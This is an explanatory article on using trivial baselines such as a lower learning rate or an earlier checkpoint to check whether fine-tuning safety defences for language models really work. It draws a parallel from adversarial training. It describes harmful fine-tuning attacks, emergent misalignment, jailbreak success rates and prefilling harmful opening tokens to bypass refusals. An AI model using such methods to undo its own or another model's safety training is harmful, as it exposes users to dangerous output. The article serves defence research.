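# Trivial baselines in AI safety research: when training less explains a defence's reported gain

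## What is compared when a safety method is tested?

A trivial baseline is a simple, low-effort change that researchers test alongside a new method to see how much of the method's benefit the change would bring by itself. In work on the safety of language models, this comparison matters most for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific dataset. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In response, researchers have developed many defences, which are methods meant to keep a model safe during or after fine-tuning. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty in *SafeTune*.

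Many of these defences also make the model learn less from the new data, train on less of it, or take fewer training steps. Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect and requires no new method.

### Fine-tuning in brief

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned chat model. Customers who want a model for a narrower task, such as sorting support tickets, fine-tune an aligned model on their own examples. Some do this on their own machines, and others upload their data to a provider such as OpenAI, which runs the training.

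Training consists of many small corrections. The training program takes a few examples, measures how poorly the model predicts the desired answers (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Each update is called a gradient step, and the examples used to compute it are a batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

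Most experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ (4,096 × $r$) and $A$ ($r$ × 4,096), and the model computes with $W + BA$. At $r = 16$, the add-on has about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

### Three settings in which researchers test defences

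In the mildest setting, the user's data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports training Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, for one epoch on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful before the training and 16.1% afterwards (at a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. After one epoch on Dolly, another general instruction set, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT, a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which was substantially higher than before training.

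A harsher test mixes harmful examples into the user's data. In their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write the harmful share as $p$, so $p = 0$ means that all the data is harmless. *Panacea* (2025), a defence paper with a typical set-up, uses 10% by default. The remaining data comes from an ordinary task, such as SST2, in which the model labels the sentiment of a sentence. The user may be an attacker or may have failed to clean the data. Huang and colleagues show that accuracy on the ordinary task barely changes as the harmful share grows, so it gives little warning.

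In this setting, users choose the data, while the provider controls the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps, and may filter or edit what users upload. A provider could therefore already lower the learning rate, which makes that baseline a real option as well as a scientific control.

The remaining setting uses narrow harmful data, meaning thousands of examples of one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Some models trained on such data also become harmful on unrelated questions, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained models on 5,900 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as finance or health. A model trained on the finance data does the task well if it still gives wrong financial advice, and it is safe if the harm goes no further. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that these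 two goals conflict directly, which makes the test stricter than most.

Researchers in this last setting already subtract one kind of baseline. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained a twin of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the twins as emergent misalignment, since any fine-tuning can degrade a model a little. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted a bad behaviour as having emerged only if it rose significantly and by more than the same model drifts when trained on harmless questions and answers.

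### Where defences act

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when they act, *DataShield* (2026) sorts them by whether they work on weights or data, and Seth and colleagues sort them by technique. Where a method acts is the most useful guide for choosing a baseline, because it determines which part of the training the method may unintentionally reduce.

With some defences, the provider hardens the model before fine-tuning. Vaccine, one of the examples in *Antibody* (2026), adds small disturbances to the model's internal representations during safety training, so that later drift does less damage. TAR uses meta-learning (training that anticipates later training) to keep the model's loss on harmful examples high even after someone fine-tunes on them. The provider does this work once and can then serve any number of users. A possible side effect is that the model resists learning in general,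 including what users want to teach it.

Other defences change the data. Filters delete examples that seem likely to damage safety; SEAL, for instance, trains a ranking model that favours examples consistent with safe behaviour. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the user's dataset. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that instruction at test time. Huang and colleagues and *Surgery* (2026) both group filters with methods that alter the training process, but filters have the distinct side effect of reducing the amount of training data.

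Defences that act during training usually add a penalty to the loss or freeze part of the model. Many penalise distance from the starting model. BLOCK-EM, the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, is more selective. It minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}}$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $L_{\text{block}}$ grows only when training pushes any of 20 chosen internal features in the direction linked to misalignment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With any such penalty, the weights may simply move less.

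Finally, a defence can edit the weights after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA estimates a "safety subspace" from the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned version. Where a LoRA update departs too far from that subspace, SafeLoRA projects it onto the subspace, discarding part of the update. If the discarded part includes some of what the model learned about the user's task, the edit undoes some of the fine-tuning.

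This scheme does not cover separate safety classifiers or *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), which attaches a small network that sends harmful prompts to a refusal. Neither changes the fine-tuned weights, so less training cannot explain their effect.

### The two numbers

Nearly every paper on fine-tuning defences reports a harmful-response rate and a measure of task performance. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Aliev and colleagues, for example, gave each model 700 requests from the BeaverTails collection and had a moderation model judge the answers. Other papers use the terms "attack success rate" or "harmful score", and some have GPT-4 rate the answers on a five-point scale or just search them for certain phrases. Task performance is how well the model does what the user trained it to do, measured, for example,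 by the percentage of school mathematics problems it gets right.

A low harmful-response rate proves little by itself, because a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also have one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), ordinary LoRA training on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems, raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.9% to 68.5%, with a harmful-response rate of 6.9%. The safest SafeLoRA version, which would rank first on safety alone, had a rate of 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%, so it had lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Another SafeLoRA version, which the researchers chose for its accuracy, reached 67.8% with a harmful-response rate of 3.2%.

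A model can also appear safer because it works less well. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training for more epochs sometimes made small models comply with fewer harmful requests when tested in the language of the training data, and suggests that this was because the models had become less capable. A model that refuses everything scores very well on harmful requests, so Seth and colleagues also test with harmless questions that sound alarming, and count a refusal as an error.

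The measurement can also fail in the other direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, after which it answered many safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard, the safety classifier they used as judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The task score alone would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on ARC had risen. The researchers recommend also measuring whether the answers are coherent.

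### Measuring the training dose

To check whether a defence works by training the model less, one needs a measure of "less". The training dose is how much training a model has received, and the simplest count is the number of gradient steps:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Schreiber and Goldstein trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples with a batch size of 128. That makes 42 full batches and a last batch of 24, so the run took 43 steps.

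Suppose a filter now removes 20% of those examples and everything else stays the same. The remaining 4,320 examples take 4,320 / 128 = 33.75, or 34 steps. In general, $0.8N$ examples at fixed epochs and batch size give 0.8 times as many steps regardless of which examples were removed, so a random filter would shorten the training just as much. Researchers could restore the original number of steps by training for 1.25 epochs, but this would also change how often the model sees each remaining example.

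Steps are a crude measure of training because examples differ in length. The Alpaca subset that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used has 12,750 training examples with answers averaging 676 tokens, while their ARC set has 2,201 examples with one-token answers. At equal batch size, an epoch on Alpaca takes about six times as many steps as an epoch on ARC but contains nearly 4,000 times as many answer tokens. A filter that tends to delete long answers also removes a larger share of the answer tokens than of the examples.

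The number of steps also does not show how large each update was. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps takes this into account. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser that rescales the gradient, each weight moves by very roughly the learning rate at every step, so the sum approximates the length of the path the weights take during training.

This sum makes it possible to compare different schedules. Many runs start at a high learning rate and lower it in a straight line to zero. Take a start of 7.5e-5. Pair the first step with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair of learning rates adds up to 7.5e-5, so the average over the run is 3.75e-5, and over $T$ steps

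$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t = \frac{7.5\times10^{-5}}{2}\,T = 3.75\times10^{-5}\,T$$

which is what a constant learning rate of 3.75e-5 gives. (Some software reaches zero one step after the end, which adds about 1% to a run of 93 steps.) Ustaomeroglu and Qu relied on this equivalence when they moved from one epoch to several. Their single-epoch runs, 93 steps at a batch size of 64, used the falling schedule. For the longer runs they chose the constant 3.75e-5, so that the updates in the first epoch would be "roughly comparable" in size, though they add that none of their analyses rests on the match. Either way the first epoch sums to about 0.0035, and a second epoch at the constant rate doubles it.

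Two runs with equal learning-rate sums can still differ. With the falling schedule, the largest updates come early and later ones shrink, while with the constant schedule the updates are still full-size at the end. Comparing the sums across different LoRA set-ups also means little, because LoRA normally multiplies the weights it adds by a constant that varies from paper to paper.

The remaining measure is the distance between the final weights and the starting weights, $\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert$. It can be much shorter than the path if the steps partly cancel. Some researchers prefer to measure drift inside the model, as Huang and colleagues do by comparing its internal representations of the same safety examples before and after fine-tuning. Weight distance is the natural measure for defences that hold a model near its starting point. It will usually be smaller under these defences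 than under plain fine-tuning (fine-tuning with no safety method added) because they are designed to reduce it.

### The trivial baselines

Each baseline below copies a side effect that some defence may have, and leaves out the defence's special ingredient.

| Baseline | What it changes | Defences it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Every step is smaller | Penalties, hardened models, edits to finished weights |
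| Fewer steps | A separate, shorter run | Filters, and methods that spend part of their steps on safety data |
| Earlier checkpoint | The same run, stopped sooner | Any method that slows learning |
| Random subset | Deletes as many examples as the filter, at random | Filters |
| Placebo prompt | Adds an irrelevant instruction during training only | Inoculation prompting |
| Ordinary safety examples | Mixes harmful requests with refusals into the data | Methods that need a safety dataset |

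Some papers with other aims also support a lower learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which is about an attack, mentions it as a possible simple mitigation. Huang and colleagues use a learning rate of 1e-5 for their own demonstrations, partly because the model still learns its task while its harmful-response rate rises little. They expect a mainstream provider to prefer such a setting.

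Taking an earlier checkpoint from a training run is equivalent to training for fewer steps if the learning rate is constant, but not if it falls during the run. Consider a 43-step run whose learning rate falls linearly to zero. By step 20 it has used 47% of its steps but about 71% of its summed learning rate, because the early steps are the largest. A separate 20-step run, whose learning rate starts at the same value and also falls linearly to zero, receives only 47% of the longer run's total, so describing both as "20 steps" would hide a large difference in the amount of training.

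The placebo prompt controls for a subtler side effect. When every training example carries the same added sentence, a model may learn to show the new behaviour mainly when that sentence is present, so the behaviour fades at test time, when the sentence is gone. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes tests of this with irrelevant additions, such as a remark about the direction in which Venus spins. The results vary with the set-up. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the meaningful prompts reduced emergent misalignment and an irrelevant prompt did not, but in the later tests on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt reduced it significantly.

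Mixing safety examples into the training data is itself a published defence (SafeInstr). It belongs on the list because many newer methods assume that the provider already has harmful requests paired with safe answers. To be tested fairly, a method that needs these examples should be compared with simply adding them to the training data.

A gain in safety supports a method's stated mechanism only if a baseline that shares the method's side effects does not produce the same gain. Suppose plain fine-tuning leaves a harmful-response rate of 30%, a new penalty lowers it to 12%, and a lower learning rate lowers it to 14% at the same task performance. A paper on the penalty could truthfully report an improvement of 18 percentage points, but lowering the learning rate alone achieves 16 of them. On HEx-PHI, a common test with 330 harmful prompts, the remaining two points amount to about seven answers.

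After a tie of this kind, researchers can't tell from the experiment whether the gain came from the penalty's proposed mechanism or from less training. The penalty still helps, since a model at 12% is safer than one at 30% whatever the cause, but a provider has little reason to use the more complicated method.

Under the rule, the baseline must also share the side effect in question. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 randomly chosen internal features as a control, and misalignment did not fall. This is good evidence against the claim that any penalty of this form would reduce misalignment. It is weaker evidence against the claim that less training explains the gain, because fine-tuning may hardly move 20 random features. The penalty would then stay close to zero, and the control model would train almost as freely as it would without one. Lowering the learning rate until task performance matches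 that of the defended model would test the effect of less training directly.

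## Has a trivial baseline erased safety gains before?

Yes, most clearly in image classification. In 2018 and 2019, researchers published a series of improvements on a method for making classifiers resistant to deliberately altered images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, then showed that an earlier checkpoint from the original method did about as well as nearly all of the improved versions.

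### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph may see a dog after tiny changes to the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training the model on the worst such changes:

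$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single colour value may change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random small change and repeats

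$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big)$$

At each step, the program works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon = 8$, $\alpha = 2$ and seven steps, on colour values that run from 0 to 255. The network then takes one normal gradient step on the altered images, so each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

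The usual score is robust error, the share of test images that the model misclassifies under attack. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 54.2% against a 20-step attack. It also misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same network with ordinary training.

The best-known successor was TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES trains on the original image and adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the original and altered images differ. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4%, almost ten percentage points below the 53.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack.

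### The earlier checkpoint

Rice and colleagues repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment and plotted robust error, the share of images the model misclassifies under attack, on both the training and test images. The run lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust test error dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed for the rest of the run and ended at 51.4%, while robust error on the training images kept falling, a pattern Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

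Error on unaltered images, the usual measure of performance, fell slightly from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem.

The same thing happened on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Largest change to a colour value | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 of 255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
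| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least clear. Rice and colleagues continued training a model that others had released, and its robust error varied a lot from epoch to epoch. They also tried attacks that limit the total change to an image rather than the change to each value. With these attacks, robust error again rose after its low point, by 1.2 points (SVHN) to 31.8 points (ImageNet).

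To compare with TRADES, Rice and colleagues used the original PGD method to train a wide residual network, the type Zhang and colleagues had used. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, the network's best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES also overfitted. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code on the PGD method's training schedule, its robust error ended at 50.6%, within a point of the PGD method's 51.4%.

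Picking the checkpoint with the best test score is a form of cheating, because the choice uses the test images. To see how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than stopping early. Two penalties on large weights and two ways of varying the training images all left robust error at 48.8% or higher at the end of training. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, combined with early stopping, lowered robust error to 40.2%.

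Rice and colleagues claimed that early stopping could match "virtually all" recent improvements, although they examined TRADES most closely. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that two separate leaderboards of defences supported the broader claim.

The parallel with fine-tuning is imperfect because an image classifier starts with no resistance to attack and acquires it during training, whereas a chat model is already aligned when fine-tuning begins. The classifier's best checkpoint therefore comes partway through training, with half a point less ordinary accuracy. The chat model's safest checkpoint may be the one that has learned least about the user's task, a trade-off researchers have since studied in emergent misalignment.

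### How the field missed it

Researchers had been comparing the old method at the end of its training with a new method that stopped at a favourable point. The old method's schedule ran for 200 epochs. The TRADES paper describes training for 100 epochs, but Rice and colleagues noticed that the public code stopped after 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust error tends to be lowest.

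In their own measurements, which used a slightly stronger attack, the gap between the methods depends on when training stops. The old method at the end of training (51.4%) looks 6.4 points worse than TRADES at its best (45.0%). The gap is 0.8 points if both methods run to the end, and the old method is ahead by 1.8 points if both stop at their best checkpoint.

Researchers had little reason to suspect that an earlier checkpoint might be better than the final one. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving as training continues, so people train for as long as they can. Mądry and colleagues published a training curve, but it showed only the loss on attacked training images. They took its steady fall as evidence of "an increasingly robust classifier".

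Papers also differed in settings other than stopping time. Pang and colleagues compiled the settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found run lengths from 30 to 300 epochs and three different values of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In their tests on one network, raising weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-4 reduced error against a 10-step attack by about seven points and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images.

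This complicates the verdict on TRADES, because Rice and colleagues had trained the old method with a weight decay of 5e-4, while TRADES used 2e-4. Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both values and kept the best checkpoint each time. They measured robust error with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*:

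| Method | Weight decay 2e-4 | Weight decay 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original PGD training | 51.3% | 47.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 46.2% |

TRADES has the lower robust error in both columns. The old method does better only when it has the higher weight decay and TRADES has the lower one, as in the 2020 comparison, so the trivial baseline had benefited from an unequal setting of its own. TRADES still seems to have a real advantage, but of about two points rather than ten. It is also about two points less accurate on unaltered images (84.0% against 86.1% at the higher weight decay), so someone who valued robustness and accuracy on unaltered images equally would see no gain.

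### More data removed the effect

Early stopping worked so well partly because the datasets were small. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to make up to 50 million new images resembling those in CIFAR-10. They mixed these into the training data for TRADES, an adversarial training method. An epoch always contained 50,000 images, regardless of how many had been generated, so runs with equal epochs and batch sizes took the same number of training steps.

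Without generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 86, with a robust error of 45.4% under AutoAttack. By the end of the run, the error had risen to 55.1%. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 370, and its robust error of 36.3% was almost the same as the 36.2% at the end. Training for 2,400 epochs with these images lowered the error further, to 32.7%.

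Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images, training for 400 epochs each time. Without generated images, robust error rose by 9.1 points between the best checkpoint and the last. The rise was 6.9 points with 50,000 generated images, 5.4 with 100,000 and 0.8 with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, it was essentially zero.

Since these runs all took the same number of steps, the length of training can't be the whole cause of robust overfitting. Repetition probably plays a part. In 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, the model trains on each image 400 times. In the run with 20 million generated images, those images made up four-fifths of every epoch, so the model saw each original image about 80 times and the average generated image less than once. But repeating the originals doesn't seem harmful in itself, since the 2,400-epoch run used each one about 480 times without overfitting.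 Wang and colleagues say the cause is still debated, and that a shortage of data is one widely held explanation.

An early checkpoint is thus a strong baseline when a model makes many passes over a small dataset, but it may add nothing when data is plentiful. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is also much milder when the attack is weak, changing each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. Changing the training objective can also remove the need to stop early. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such method, BETA-AT, whose last and best checkpoints perform about equally well.

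### Audits in other fields

Two other areas of image research went through similar corrections in 2020. One was metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together in a numerical space. Many papers had reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some of the old method's low scores apparently came from a flawed 2016 implementation, and later papers kept citing them instead of rerunning the method. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave every method the same network, output size, image augmentation and optimiser, and tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search on data separate from the test set. No newer method beat the contrastive loss at finding a matching image on bird photographs, though the best newer methods led by three to four percentage points on cars and on retail products.

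*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods meant to help a classifier cope with kinds of images that were absent from its training data, such as sketches when it has trained on photographs. The researchers gave plain training and the specialised methods the same network, image augmentation, number of settings to try (20 per method) and rule for choosing among them. Across seven datasets, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best of eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%. On one dataset of coloured digits, the advantage of a method called IRM depended on the rule for choosing settings. IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for plain training when the researchers chose settings using images from the test domain, but 51.8% against 52.0% when they used only images from the training domains.

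Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved this baseline further in *ERM++* by also tuning the length of plain training, its starting weights and its regularisation (measures against overfitting). Plain training then outperformed all the leading specialised methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets.

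## How does safety change as a model is trained for longer?

Under plain fine-tuning, harm often rises within the first few steps and then plateaus at a level that depends heavily on the data. In some runs it later falls again. Trivial baselines such as stopping early or lowering the learning rate help only where harm is still rising, so how much they can achieve depends on the shape of this curve.

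### Misalignment and training loss

Training loss shows how much a model has learned from its data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared this loss with how harmfully models answered unrelated questions. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Phi-4) on narrow datasets such as insecure code and bad advice about money, medicine or cars. Judge models then scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

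In most combinations of model and data, misalignment rose with the logarithm of the falling loss $L$:

$$\text{harmlessness score} \approx a + b \log L, \qquad b > 0$$

Each time the loss halves, safety therefore falls by about the same number of points. The fit was not perfect, and in some runs, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a model that learned the bad advice equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice for about 300 steps with several schedules, some of which lowered the learning rate smoothly while others raised and lowered it repeatedly. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score.

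With only 24 test questions, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points. With 200 or 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, which suggests that most of the original gap was noise. Across these runs, loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the alignment score on 320 harmful questions, accounting for roughly 70% of the variation, and 0.51 with the score on 200 general questions, accounting for roughly a quarter.

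The schedule test covers one model and one dataset. Its runs averaged only about 22 out of 100 for harmlessness on the harmful questions, so the test mostly compares models that had already lost much of their safety. Still, if a new schedule appears to reduce emergent misalignment, a higher training loss is the first explanation to check.

### Harm after a few steps and after many

Two other papers measured harm at different points in training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and separately on two harmless tasks, summarising chats (SAMSum) and writing database queries (SQL Create Context). They tested the models on HEx-PHI and counted an answer as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five ratings.

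In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data that looks harmless but damages safety. They reworded Alpaca instructions until the model became more likely to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to answer where it would otherwise refuse. They measured safety after 300 and 1,000 steps, which is 1.2 and 4 epochs with 1,000 examples and a batch size of 4. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full assistance).

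| Model and training data | Before | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples | 1.5% | 87.9% (6 steps) | 88.9% (25 epochs) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% (10 steps) | 14.9% (over 600 steps) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAMSum | 1.5% | 22.1% (10 steps) | 25.5% (over 600 steps) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reworded Alpaca | about 1 | 2.56 (300 steps) | 2.47 (1,000 steps) |
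| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary Alpaca | about 1 | 1.04 (300 steps) | 1.04 (1,000 steps) |

On the two harmless tasks, 86% to 90% of the total damage occurred in the first ten steps, which made up less than 2% of the training. A provider who stopped either run halfway would have gained almost nothing in safety. With the reworded Alpaca data, more than tripling the number of steps barely changed the harm score.

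The harmful-response rate rose fastest when the model was trained on the harmful examples, from 22.4% after two steps to 76.4% after four. A method that only halved the speed of learning could therefore appear to cut the rate after four steps by 54 percentage points.

Training on ordinary Alpaca data barely affected Llama-3.2-3B's safety at either point, although the same dataset had clearly weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety in the 2023 experiment. The two experiments used different models, training methods and judges, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results.

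### Rankings that change with the dose

If harm grows at different speeds under different training methods, a comparison made at one amount of training may not hold at another. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training with six objectives (the quantities that training minimises or maximises) on fixed budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The data was harmless and came from mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. All runs used the same LoRA settings and a learning rate of 2e-5.

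The simplest objective was plain fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a similar comparison to the plain fine-tuning loss. Another objective penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. The remaining two were inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control word such as "safe" before each prompt.

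Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often five known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded. Models trained with the six objectives were about equally vulnerable at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens, results for five models clustered by model family rather than by objective. The objectives separated at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where plain fine-tuning and DPO became vulnerable fastest and ORPO was the most robust. Testing only at the smallest budget would have given no reason to prefer any of the objectives.

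The ranking of methods also depended on the safety test. On a questionnaire for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, differences appeared only at 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens. Models trained with inoculation prompting, which had done well against jailbreaks, drifted about as much as models trained with plain fine-tuning. Models trained with ORPO or the penalty on output changes showed no measurable drift.

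These results are stronger evidence that the amount of training affects safety than they are for any particular ranking of the objectives. On GSM8K, averaged over all budgets, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time against models trained with ORPO, 8.5% with plain fine-tuning, 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 11.5% with the penalty on output changes. Inoculation prompting and the penalty therefore did worse than plain fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both slow the growth of vulnerability. On the other three datasets, the confidence intervals of all six objectives overlap.

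ORPO also had an advantage in its data, since its rejected answers included unsafe ones. DPO received such pairs too and did much worse, so the extra data can't fully explain ORPO's result. ORPO may also have learned less. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 60.0% of the problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting, while jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. ORPO's 0.6-point advantage in safety is small compared with its 13.5-point deficit in accuracy. All the runs had processed the same number of tokens, but they had not reached the same task performance.

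### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may explain why ten steps cause most of the loss in safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the unaligned base version of the model to begin with "I cannot fulfill", its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 5.4%. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the aligned model, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

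If safety depends on a few opening tokens, fine-tuning can weaken it by changing only those tokens. The gradients at those positions are also unusually large, even on harmless data. An aligned chat model assigns very high probability to starting a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a dataset of summaries or database queries starts directly with the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that correcting this mismatch takes large steps early in training, which also disturb the openings of refusals.

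To test the idea, they built a training loss that holds some token positions close to the starting model. It multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the fraction compares the probability of the desired token under the current and the starting model. The weight is 1 at first and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. With a weak setting at every position, training on the harmful examples still led to a harmful-response rate of 86.2%. Strengthening it for the first five tokens alone reduced the rate to 4.6%. A strong setting everywhere was safer still, at 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K collapsed to 2.1%.

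This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter. However, the runs with the new loss also used a warm-up, meaning that the learning rate rose gradually to its full value over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues checked what the warm-up did by itself:

| Training data | Plain | Plain, warm-up | New loss | New loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
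| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

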